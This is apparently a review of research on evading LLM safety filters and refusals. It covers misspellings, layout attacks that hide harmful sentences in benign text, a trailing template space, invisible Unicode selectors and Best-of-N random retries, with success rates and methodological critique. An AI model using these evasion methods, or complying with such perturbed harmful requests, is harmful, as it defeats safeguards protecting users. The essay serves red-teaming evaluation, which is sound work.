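| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 25–55% | 38.2% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 11–39% | 32.9% | 32.9% | 83–88% |
| Google Perspective | 6–38% | 32.4% | 32.5% | 94–99% |
| OpenAI moderation | 3–22% | 18.5% | 18.9% | 97–100% |
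| GPT-4o | 0–11% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 96–98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0–8% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 88–93% |

The rates for DeepWordBug and TextBugger include sentences that the systems missed in plain text, and those may make up most of the total. For every system in the table, the rate after misspelling lies within the range for plain text. The rates for the two attacks also differ by at most 2 points on each of the 13 systems, as one would expect if both consisted mostly of the same sentences missed in plain text. A homoglyph attack in the same comparison did only slightly better.

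So these two attacks, which were very effective against the classifiers of 2018, seem to have added little here. This is consistent with the 72% that Hackett and colleagues found for Azure, because they tested Azure's detector of injections and jailbreaks, while Yang's team tested its separate filter for harmful content. Several of Hackett and colleagues' changes also alter far more of the text than a few misspellings do.

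### Text that people see and guards miss

The layout attack scatters the words of a harmful sentence through a harmless text, such as a five-star hotel review, and marks them with highlighting, bold type, colour or circled letters. A person can read the sentence by following the marked words, but a filter receives one long string of characters in which those words are far apart and surrounded by harmless ones.

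Yang and colleagues first tested which layouts people could read. They combined six ways of placing the words, three ways of splitting them and six visual styles, which gave 108 layouts. In a first survey, 120 people compared pairs of layouts. In a second, 250 people saw texts in the 21 best layouts and were asked to type out any harmful words they saw. After the researchers checked the typed answers, recognition rates ranged from 72% to 92%. The rate was highest for whole words that were highlighted and placed at random.

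The last column of the table shows the results for that best layout. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma caught none of the texts on the first attempt, and Azure, the most resistant, caught between 12% and 17%. With three attempts, detection fell below 1%, while at least 86% of people still recognized the hidden sentence. Four older classifiers, built on BERT and its relatives, did better than most of the newer systems, catching 15% to 20% after one attempt. Perhaps they react more to single offensive words, wherever they appear.

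Recognition would probably be lower in everyday use, because the participants knew they were looking for harmful language. But when other participants judged harmless texts under the same warnings, they reported harmful content only about 3% of the time, so the warnings didn't simply make people answer yes to everything.

#### How much does the layout contribute?

Much of the evasion comes from dilution. Gröndahl and colleagues exploited the same weakness by adding common words to hateful texts. Mixing the harmful words into a harmless text, without visual styling, got about 70% of the samples past Perspective. Random placement and highlighting raised the rate to 99%.

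Yang and colleagues attribute the increase to the visual cues, but Perspective scores only text, so a yellow background can't affect its score directly. The increase could only have come from the codes that mark the highlighting in the text, or from some other difference between the two sets of samples, such as the placement of the words. Sending the same words in the same order, with and without those codes, would show which explanation is right. The highlighting clearly does help human readers, who would otherwise have trouble finding the message.

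The most successful layout keeps the usual spelling of every harmful word, so it is hardly a character-level change. Converting odd characters back to standard letters would do nothing against it. A platform could remove the highlighting before anyone sees the post. This would not help the filter, but it would make the hidden sentence much harder for people to find.

### From passing a guard to getting harmful help

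A harmful post on a social network does harm once it passes the filter and someone reads it. Yang and colleagues measured both steps, so their results come close to measuring the harm. With a chatbot, the model must also do what the text asks. None of these studies ran a set of altered requests through both a guard and a model and counted the harmful answers.

Hackett and colleagues state that altered texts remain useful to an attacker, but their success rates measure only whether the texts got past the detector. Most models can probably still read a text after some of the twelve changes but may not be able to after others, so an average over all twelve doesn't show how many of the texts that passed would have worked as attacks.

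Schulz and colleagues passed altered text to a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in two demonstrations. In one, the text asked the model to repeat its earlier instructions in French. The model translated the request itself instead, with or without the extra letters. In the other, the text asked for a password, and the model refused both the altered and unaltered versions. The altered text evaded detection in both demonstrations, but neither attack succeeded.

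The demonstrations can't show whether altering a request makes an attack more or less effective, because neither request worked in its original spelling. A useful test would start with requests that work without a guard, alter them, and count how many get past the guard and still work.

The layout attack may well fail at the last step, when the protected model has to act on the hidden text. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini as filters, but these are also the kind of model that a guard would protect. If they don't detect a harmful sentence scattered through a hotel review, they are unlikely to act on it. An attacker could add instructions for finding the sentence, but a guard might detect those. For chatbots, misspellings that a model reads easily are therefore a greater concern than layout, which is mainly a danger to human readers.

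An output filter can still stop a harmful answer after the model produces it, but the 15 guards in Oblakov and colleagues' comparison missed between 16% and 69% of harmful Russian replies. The exact rates are uncertain because the test had only 61 such replies and presented each one without the request that led to it. Llama Guard 4 missed 69% of the replies, though it had missed only 16% of altered requests.

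## Experiments that change a harmful request once

The simplest way to test a language model's refusals is to send it a harmful request in plain spelling, send the same request with one fixed kind of change, and compare the responses. Many experiments collect only one response to each version. This is risky because chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can be refused one time and answered the next.

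### What happens when nothing changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this variation on 876 unaltered harmful requests. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request under 20 settings, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses tokens. A judge model labelled every answer as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. The range was 13% to 24% at the highest temperature alone, and 5% to 12% at temperature zero, where the output should hardly vary. Some of the variation was noise from the judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, the least stable requests were for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether an answer does any harm.

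In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times. All 50 requests succeeded at least once when any answer without the usual refusal phrases counted as a success. Only half succeeded when judged by the model Qwen3-30B, which also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. An experiment that tries an altered request many times and the plain one only once could therefore show a large effect even if the alteration did nothing.

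The choice of judge matters especially for altered text, because a model that misreads a request rarely refuses it. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into less common languages, the success rate was 96% if every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge. Of the 50 answers they reviewed from one model, 31 were only translations of the request back into English.

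Chouldechova and colleagues show that a comparison of two systems is biased if the judge makes different errors on each. The same arithmetic applies to two spellings of a request. If a share α of the answers is truly harmful, and the judge catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the reported rate is

αs + (1 − α)f

Suppose 5% of answers are harmful whether the request is plain or altered, and the judge detects 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other answers to plain requests and 30% of the confused but harmless answers to altered ones, the reported rates of harmful answers are about 6% for plain requests and 33% for altered ones.

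A good one-change experiment would therefore also repeat the plain request, to see how much the answers vary when nothing is changed. Its judge would check whether each answer helps with the request, and would count misunderstandings separately. None of the studies below does all of this.

### One space at the end of the template

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect described in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* when an error in another experiment left an extra space at the end of a model's chat template. The template is the fixed text around the user's words, usually general instructions and labels for the user's and the assistant's turns. The extra space comes after the assistant's label, where the model begins its answer.

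They then tested 14 open models on 100 AdvBench requests and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers, usual template | With one space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama 7B | 1% | 92% |
| Guanaco 13B | 12% | 93% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1% | 72% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
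| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 37% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports no repeated sampling of the unchanged requests. Random variation could easily explain the 6-point rise for MPT, and perhaps the 11-point rise for Falcon, but it couldn't plausibly explain the rise from 3% to 100%.

Judging answers by refusal phrases worked better here than it did for translated requests, probably because the request stayed intact. Lin and colleagues read 80 answers and agreed with the automatic classification of 74. They didn't measure how useful the answers were, and one of their examples of success is a fake news item announcing that the moon has landed on the White House. Adding other characters, such as # and +, also worked on some models but produced more gibberish.

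#### Why a space might matter

Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so a space rarely forms its own token. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 web texts through six tokenizers to see which tokens follow a lone space. The next token was a number at least 96% of the time for five of the tokenizers, and 53% of the time for Falcon's. The researchers suggest that a lone space therefore prompts the model to begin a numbered list, which it then tends to continue instead of refusing the request.

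This fits Guanaco, Mistral and Vicuna, whose replies never began with a number under the usual template but did so 82% to 98% of the time after the added space. It fits other models less well. Replies from ChatGLM, Falcon and the original Llama didn't begin with numbers, but their rates still rose. Llama 3's tokenizer shows the same pattern of numbers after lone spaces, but the added space hardly affected the model.

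Llama 2 may be protected because it normally starts every answer with a space, so an added space is not unusual input for it. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained two copies of Vicuna 7B on the same 1,000 examples, but added a space at the start of each example for one copy. With an added space, that copy gave harmful answers to 23% of requests, compared with 99% for the other. The copies differed only in the space, so this is good evidence that training with the space matters, whether or not lists are the reason. Other punctuation still drew harmful answers from the copy trained with the space.

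#### Who could add the space

An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot can't add this space, because everything the user types, including a space at the end, goes before the assistant's label. In the preprint of the study, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) mention that an attacker could add it by intercepting the text on its way to the model or by editing a template in a shared software library. They also point out that an engineer could easily add a space by mistake without noticing. People who run an open model themselves can edit the template, but they also have other ways to remove the model's refusals. The finding is therefore more useful as a warning to developers than as a measure of what users can do.

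Some commercial services let developers write the start of the model's answer. Lin and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Starting the answer with a space did not increase the rate of harmful answers, which stayed at 0% for Claude and fell from 19% to 15% for GPT-3.5. Starting it with "1" raised the rates to 28% and 58%, but a "1" already commits the model to a list, so this result has more to do with competing objectives than with spacing.

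### Seven open models, with and without a baseline

Sarabamoun compared four classes of change on seven open models: Unicode control characters, which are invisible or change the direction of the text; homoglyphs, which are look-alike characters; structural changes, which reorder letters or break up words with spaces and punctuation; and encodings such as Base64.

| Model | Control characters | Homoglyphs | Structural | Average of these three (calculated) | Encodings |
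|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 52% | 42% | 44% | 46% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 92% | 84% | 84% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84% | 80% | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 28% | 26% | 66% | 40% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 82% | 86% | 86% | 85% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56% | 56% | 72% | 61% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4% | 10% | 32% | 15% | 28% |
| Average (calculated) | 55% | 56% | 65% | 58% | 66% |

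Sarabamoun concluded that encodings worked best, but their average, which includes leetspeak, is only about 1 point above the average for structural changes. Results vary far more between models than between classes of change. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 resisted better than the 14B and 32B versions.

The comparison has no rate for unaltered prompts, so it can't show how much any of the changes contributed. It is also based on only 10 prompts, which Sarabamoun altered in many ways. Most answers were judged using keyword rules and pattern matching, and unclear cases were checked by hand.

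*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) supplied the missing plain-text baseline. Five open models answered each of 300 harmful requests once in plain text and once in each of six altered forms. A large judge model labelled each answer as harmful, safe, a misunderstanding or impossible to classify, using "harmful" only for answers that gave practical help.

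| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, homoglyphs | Harmful, leetspeak | Harmful, invisible characters | Misunderstood, leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 10% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 3% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 59% | 8% | 82% | 84% |

None of the small increases in the table was statistically significant. Mistral gave harmful answers to 91% of the plain requests, so its rates in Sarabamoun's comparison may be high simply because it rarely refuses.

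The two studies disagree most sharply on encodings. Mistral's rate was 90% in Sarabamoun's test, but in Maddula's, the model gave no harmful answers to Base64 requests and misunderstood 97% of them. It often claimed to have decoded the text, then answered a harmless question that wasn't in the request, in one case with a recipe for tomato sauce. A judge that looks for refusal phrases could count such answers as successful attacks, which may explain much of the disagreement.

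Of the 1,157 requests that got no harmful answer in plain form, 46 (4%) got one when written with homoglyphs, 18 (1.6%) with invisible characters and 10 (0.9%) with leetspeak. These counts are calculated from Maddula's totals for all five models. Larsen's results suggest that repeating the plain requests could have produced changes of that size.

The judge probably labelled too many answers as misunderstandings. A human checked 29 of these answers, from the leetspeak, Base64 and combined versions, and found two of them harmful. If the same share of all such answers were harmful, the overall harmful rate for leetspeak would be about 5% instead of 2.4%, still far below the 23% for plain text. Some versions also add emoji or a question frame, so spelling isn't the only difference between them. The invisible characters come before and after the request, so they don't break up its words.

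Aswal and Jaiswal phonetically respelled only the sensitive words, which greatly weakened refusal in two models, while Maddula's leetspeak replaced six common letters throughout. A small model may be able to interpret a request with a few respelled words because the words around them are still readable. Larger models might also interpret leetspeak better, but GPT-OSS 20B interpreted nearly all of it correctly and gave harmful answers to only 1.7% of those requests, compared with 1% of the plain ones.

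### Invisible characters after the request

Variation selectors are Unicode characters that change how the character before them looks, for example by turning a plain check mark into a coloured emoji. They display nothing after ordinary letters, but a tokenizer still turns them into tokens. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) added long sequences of these characters to the end of each of 50 AdvBench requests, without changing the requests themselves.

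| Model | Unchanged | Random selectors | Selectors found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

Only the random selectors are a one-time change. They had little or no effect on the two Llama models, so most of the success came from the search, which repeatedly altered the sequence to make a compliant first word more likely. The search requires access to the model's output probabilities, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have.

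GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and only those that got the top score of 10, meaning a full and harmful answer to the request, counted as successes. This standard is stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal, but it doesn't establish that the instructions would work. The evaluation of the attack also allowed several random attempts per request, so the 0% success rate for unchanged requests is a fair control only if they had as many attempts.

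Like the added space, the attack leaves the harmful words intact. Gao, Li and colleagues analysed one example in which the harmful phrase had the most influence on the model's first word before the attack, and the invisible characters had the most influence after it. They also used invisible characters to make the models perform a planted task, labelling text as spam, instead of the user's task. Characters chosen by a search succeeded every time on all four models, while random ones succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna, 38% on Mistral and never on the Llama models.

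### Small slips on newer models

Ordinary typos seem to change refusals in both directions. *Latent Undertow* compared answers to 50 harmful requests with and without typos on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. One misspelled version of each request had about three typos, and the other had a typo in every second word. The models always output the most likely next token, which removes most of the random variation between answers.

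In 27 of the 294 pairs of answers that the judge model compared, only one answer was a refusal. Fifteen pairs changed from refusal to compliance and 12 from compliance to refusal, a difference that could easily be chance. The changes towards compliance came mostly with the heavier typos. Some of these changes may not have mattered much. In one printed example, Llama replaced a flat refusal with a warning and general background information.

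*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) took prompts that two GPT-4-series models had refused and made small changes that preserved their meaning. The models refused more than 94% of the altered prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that got through. If each version had an independent 6% chance of success, seven versions per prompt would be enough to produce that result. The models complied much more often with requests for texts such as ransom notes than with requests for working malware, which neither model ever produced.

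The newest model in any of these experiments is Gemma 4 E4B, which is small. The experiments therefore don't show whether a single change of spelling weakens refusal in the strongest models of late 2026.

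## Experiments that retry a request with random changes

Someone whose altered request is refused can alter it in another way and try again, and needs only one harmful answer to succeed. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which grows with n even when p is small.

That formula applies to a single request with a fixed chance of success p, but a set of requests usually includes both easy and hard ones. If one request succeeds in 10% of attempts and another in 0.01%, their average is about 5%, and the formula gives a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts at that rate. In fact, the easy request would almost always succeed within 100 attempts and the hard one only about 1% of the time, for an average of about 50%. Putting the average success rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit, and the real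 figure can be far lower.

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 randomly altered versions of each of 100 harmful requests to three open models with no extra defence.

| Model | Success per attempt | Requests that succeeded within 100 attempts | Ceiling from the formula (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4% | 92% | over 99.9% |
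| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3% | 62% | 98.7% |

Gemma 2 refused or failed to help in 96% of attempts, but it gave a harmful answer to most of the requests at least once. It never gave one to 38 requests, though nearly all of these would have succeeded if every request were equally hard.

### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

Zhang's team copied its character changes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which allowed far more attempts. Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and tried up to 10,000 altered versions of each. A program scrambled letters inside words, capitalized letters at random and replaced a few characters with others. GPT-4o judged each answer, and the program stopped retrying a request after the first harmful answer.

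All the models in the table date from 2024, so the results don't describe the chatbots of late 2026.

| Model | Success within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

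With one unaltered attempt per request, the rate was 0.6% (1 of 159 requests) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers switched off Google's optional safety filter, so the Gemini results are for the model alone. They estimate that the GPT-4o runs, including the judge, cost about $9 for 100 attempts and $866 for 10,000. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) report that the attack also worked on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

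Human review matters more here than in a test with one attempt, because a judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one false success for 63% of requests. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every answer the judge flagged. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave even incomplete information relevant to the request, but they report that most successes were comprehensive.

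The review by Hughes and colleagues probably made some of the final success rates slightly too low. When the judge flagged a harmless answer, the program stopped retrying, and they later counted the request as a failure even though more attempts might have succeeded. They say this is why success rates level off for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at high numbers of attempts.

The figures for 100 and 1,000 attempts, on the other hand, are probably somewhat too high. The researchers ran one series of attempts per request and estimated the figures for fewer attempts by repeatedly shuffling the recorded ones. A request that first succeeded on attempt 200 counts as having a 50% chance of success within 100 attempts, although its first 100 attempts all failed. A request that succeeded on attempt 50 still counts as a full success. Shuffling can therefore raise the estimates for fewer attempts but never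 lower them, and it doesn't affect the figures for 10,000 attempts.

### A curve for success against attempts

Hughes and colleagues summarized each model's results with a power law:

−ln(ASR) = aN^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate, *N* is the number of attempts and ln is the natural logarithm. A larger *a* means a lower success rate at the start, and a larger *b* means that success rises faster with more attempts.

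Two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are enough to estimate a and b in the curve −ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b). Its success rate was 41% at N = 100, which gives −ln(0.41) ≈ 0.89, and 78% at N = 10,000, which gives −ln(0.78) ≈ 0.25. The value fell by a factor of about 3.6 while N grew by a factor of 100, so 100^b ≈ 3.6 and b ≈ 0.28. The result at N = 100 then gives a ≈ 0.89 × 3.6 ≈ 3.2. For N = 1,000, the curve predicts −ln(ASR) = 3.2 × 1,000^(−0.28) ≈ 0.46, a success rate of about 63%.

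A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit any two points, so the test is how well it predicts others. The reported rate at 1,000 attempts is 62.7%. At 50 attempts, the curve gives 34% and the reported rate is 33.5%. The curve describes the data very well within this range.

The curve is much less reliable outside the fitted range. At N = 1 it gives a success rate of e^(−3.2), or about 4%, but Sonnet gave harmful answers to only 0.6% of the plain requests on a single attempt. Altered text might do better than plain text on a first attempt, but the curve isn't evidence of that, because Hughes and colleagues left the first five data points out of their fits.

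The curve predicts 93% after a million attempts and 99% after roughly a billion. It always approaches 100%, which assumes that every request will eventually succeed. After 10,000 attempts, 35 of the 159 requests had produced no confirmed success on Sonnet. Some might succeed once in 20,000 attempts and others never, but the data don't show which are which.

Hughes and colleagues also tested a shorter extrapolation, fitting the curve to 1,000 attempts and predicting the result after 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and were usually too low for the models with the highest final rates. The researchers then assumed that requests that hadn't yet succeeded had a small chance of success instead of none, which reduced the error for Sonnet from 3.3 points to 0.9. But with the same correction, the forecast for requests shown to Sonnet as images was 32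 points too high, so even a tenfold extrapolation can depend heavily on what one assumes about the hardest requests.

#### Where the power law comes from

If each attempt at a request has a small chance p of succeeding, the chance that all N attempts fail is about e^(−pN), which falls exponentially as N grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues confirmed this for individual requests in Hughes and colleagues' data (*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, 2025). The average failure rate across all requests falls more slowly because the easy requests soon succeed, so the remaining failures are mostly hard requests.

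Exponential curves can average out to a power law. If each request has a fixed chance p of succeeding on any attempt, its chance of still not having succeeded after N attempts falls exponentially with N. But if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average of those chances is exactly 1/(N + 1). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law only if the very hard requests, those with p near zero, are distributed in a particular way.

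This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, its success rate rose faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the permitted attempts, so no very hard requests were left to slow the average. Hughes and colleagues report a success rate of 94% for Llama rather than 100%, presumably because human reviewers rejected some answers that had counted as successes.

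The exponent b therefore depends partly on the test set. Adding many easy requests to a test, or removing the hardest ones, will change the curve for the same model.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testing a model 10,000 times per request is slow, so it would be useful to predict the risk from a smaller test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model how the chance of success varies across requests with a Beta distribution. This is a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, and two numbers, α and β, set its shape. They estimate both from the number of successes for each request in a small test, then extend the result from n attempts to N:

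ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Increasing the attempts tenfold divides the 30% failure rate by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, which leaves about 12%. The predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts is therefore about 88%.

Feng and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that gives each request the success rate it had in the small test, and so predicts that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. The table shows the predictions for random character changes on the 159 HarmBench requests.

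| Model | Judge | Measured at 1,000 attempts | Simple prediction from 100 | Beta prediction from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | LLM classifier | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LLM classifier | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

The Beta method was off by 2.8 points on average in these four cases, and the simple method by 19. Across all three attacks in the study, the errors were 1.7 points for the Beta method and 12 for the simple method. The success rates are less certain than the predictions, because the two automatic judges that scored the answers differed by almost 10 points on Llama.

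The number of attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. With a single attempt on GPT-4.1 mini, random character changes did worse than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that gets harmful requests answered. By 15 attempts the character changes were ahead, and after 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM, as measured by the HarmBench classifier.

#### A challenge to both curves

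Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent of the power law isn't constant. In Biroli's experiments on small open models, the exponent rose from 0.1 at 2 attempts to more than 2 at a few hundred. A power law fitted to early attempts would therefore underestimate the later risk.

Biroli's alternative gives each request a barrier that the model must cross to produce a harmful answer. Each alteration adds another barrier of random height. The chances of success across requests then roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. Biroli fitted each method to 100 altered versions per request and predicted the share of requests that would still have failed after up to 10,000 versions. The power law's predictions were off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, the Beta method's by 1.3 to 1.9, and Biroli's by at most 1.2.

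Most of these experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the language model, not to the spelling. Biroli also checked that the structure of the proposed model fits the character changes from Best-of-N Jailbreaking. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though, the reported rates give an exponent that hardly changes, from 0.28 between 100 and 1,000 attempts to 0.27 between 1,000 and 10,000. The exponent rises most when nearly all requests have succeeded, and 22% still had not succeeded on Sonnet, which may explain the difference.

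After enough attempts, only the hardest request in the set is left, and the failure rate in every such curve follows that request's own exponential curve. Other researchers had reported a switch to exponential behaviour at high numbers of attempts, which Biroli attributes to the limited size of the test set. When Biroli tested random subsets of the requests, the switch came later in the larger subsets.

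Biroli also had people read 500 answers from one of the models without seeing the judges' verdicts. They found that only 14% of the answers the main judge had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those a stricter judge had flagged. The predictions held up under both judges, so the shape of the curve can be right even when the rates are far too high.

### New spellings or more attempts?

Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers to half of their requests just by repeating them unchanged, so random changes might seem effective only because they involve many attempts. To account for this, Hughes and colleagues also sent each of their 159 requests 500 times unchanged.

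At 500 attempts, altered text succeeded on about 24% of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3.5 times as many as unaltered text. The paper's main text gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Sonnet, but its cost table gives 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Sonnet, so the names are most likely swapped in the main text. If so, altered text succeeded 22 times as often as unaltered text on Sonnet and 3.5 times as often on GPT-4o. The success rates for unaltered text would then be roughly 7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5% for Sonnet and 19% for GPT-4o.

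So changing the text accounts for most of the success, and asking again accounts for some of it. Results at temperature 0 support this. Repeating an unaltered request 500 times at that setting gained almost nothing on most models, because the answers hardly varied. Altered requests still worked. After 10,000 attempts, their success rate was 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus and 28 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

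Random changes to images and recordings can also get requests past a model's refusals. Hughes and colleagues showed models images of the requests in random fonts, sizes and colours, and played them recordings at random speeds and pitches. After 7,200 attempts, images succeeded on 56% of requests for GPT-4o, and recordings succeeded on 71% for its voice version. This fits the broader explanation of why altered spelling works, which is that models refuse less reliably on many kinds of unusual input, not just fragmented words.

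#### Why a successful prompt usually fails the next time

Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt another 100 times and got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time across text, images and sound. The rate was higher for text, where the six models in their table averaged 29% at temperature 1, ranging from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing.

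The researchers conclude that the attack exploits randomness rather than discovering reliable jailbreaks. They found no clear link between the kind of change and the content of a request. Models given successful and unsuccessful prompts also failed to identify what distinguished the two.

Still, a repeat rate of 29% is far above what luck alone would produce. If every altered version of a request had the same 0.3% chance of working, a successful one would work again only 0.3% of the time. If instead 1 version in 100 had a 30% chance and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.3%, but every success would come from one of the versions with a 30% chance and would repeat 30% of the time. The search therefore seems to find versions that work much more often than average, though still unreliably.

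Biroli's model makes the same distinction between the number of altered versions, N, and the number of answers to each version, M. If all versions were equally good, sending one version 100 times would work as well as sending 100 versions once each. The more the versions differ, the more useful it is to try new ones. Biroli finds that extra answers to the same version are about as useful as new versions at first, but become less useful as their number grows.

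At a repeat rate of 29%, a single attempt to reproduce a reported jailbreak will fail about 7 times in 10, even if the report is correct. Ten attempts would reproduce it at least once about 97% of the time.

Some requests consistently took more attempts than others. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by number of attempts, the rankings for different models mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same order. But the number of attempts for a given request varied between runs, often by a factor of ten or more.

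### Model size, quantization and decoding

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, used only 25 random changes per request but tested 17 models. They altered 450 harmful requests from 45 categories, either by changing, adding or deleting characters throughout the text or by inserting one random string. To limit false alarms, they counted a request as a success only if the share of the 25 answers that complied was above a threshold. They set this threshold separately for each kind of change, using human judgments of 1,220 examples.

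Random changes raised the success rate by about 11 to 21 percentage points on the safety-trained models Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 when each model always output its most likely next token. Changing characters usually worked better than inserting a string, sometimes at least twice as well. Vega and colleagues suggest this is because character changes disrupt the tokens of the request itself. The two kinds of change differed much less in success rate on Mistral and Zephyr, which had no explicit safety training.

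Larger models were usually safer, but not always. Phi 3 Small resisted somewhat better than the smaller Phi 3 Mini, but Phi 3 Medium, the largest of the three, did worse. In the Qwen 2 family, the models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters were both safer than the smallest model, but the 1.5-billion model was the safer of the two. The models in each family may differ in safety training as well as size, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

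Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory, had little effect at 8 bits, where all changes in the success rate stayed within 5 points. At 4 bits, several models became noticeably less safe, and the success rate on Llama 3 rose by 10.5 points. Llama 2 and Zephyr hardly changed, and Qwen 2 7B appeared to become safer, but only because its answers got worse. Safety test results for the full model therefore may not hold for a compressed copy run on a home computer.

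Vega and colleagues found a result that seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues. When the model picked tokens at random, repeating an unaltered request worked better than asking once, and adding random character changes to the repeated requests mostly lowered the success rate. Deleting characters was the only change that still helped, and it did so on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

The way the two studies count success may explain much of the difference. Hughes and colleagues needed only one harmful answer among hundreds or thousands, which favours an attack that nearly always fails but occasionally works very well. Vega and colleagues required a certain share of 25 answers to comply, so their measure favours more consistent attacks. They also tested mostly small open models and made lighter changes. Their result is a good reason to include repeated unaltered requests in any test of random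 changes, but it doesn't show that such changes are useless to someone who can make many attempts.

### Results on models from 2026

Evidence on current models is limited. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made about 50,000 attempts on each model with h4rm3l, a system that builds attacks by chaining text transformations. Not all of these transformations change spelling. Only 80 attempts on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%) produced a confirmed harmful answer.

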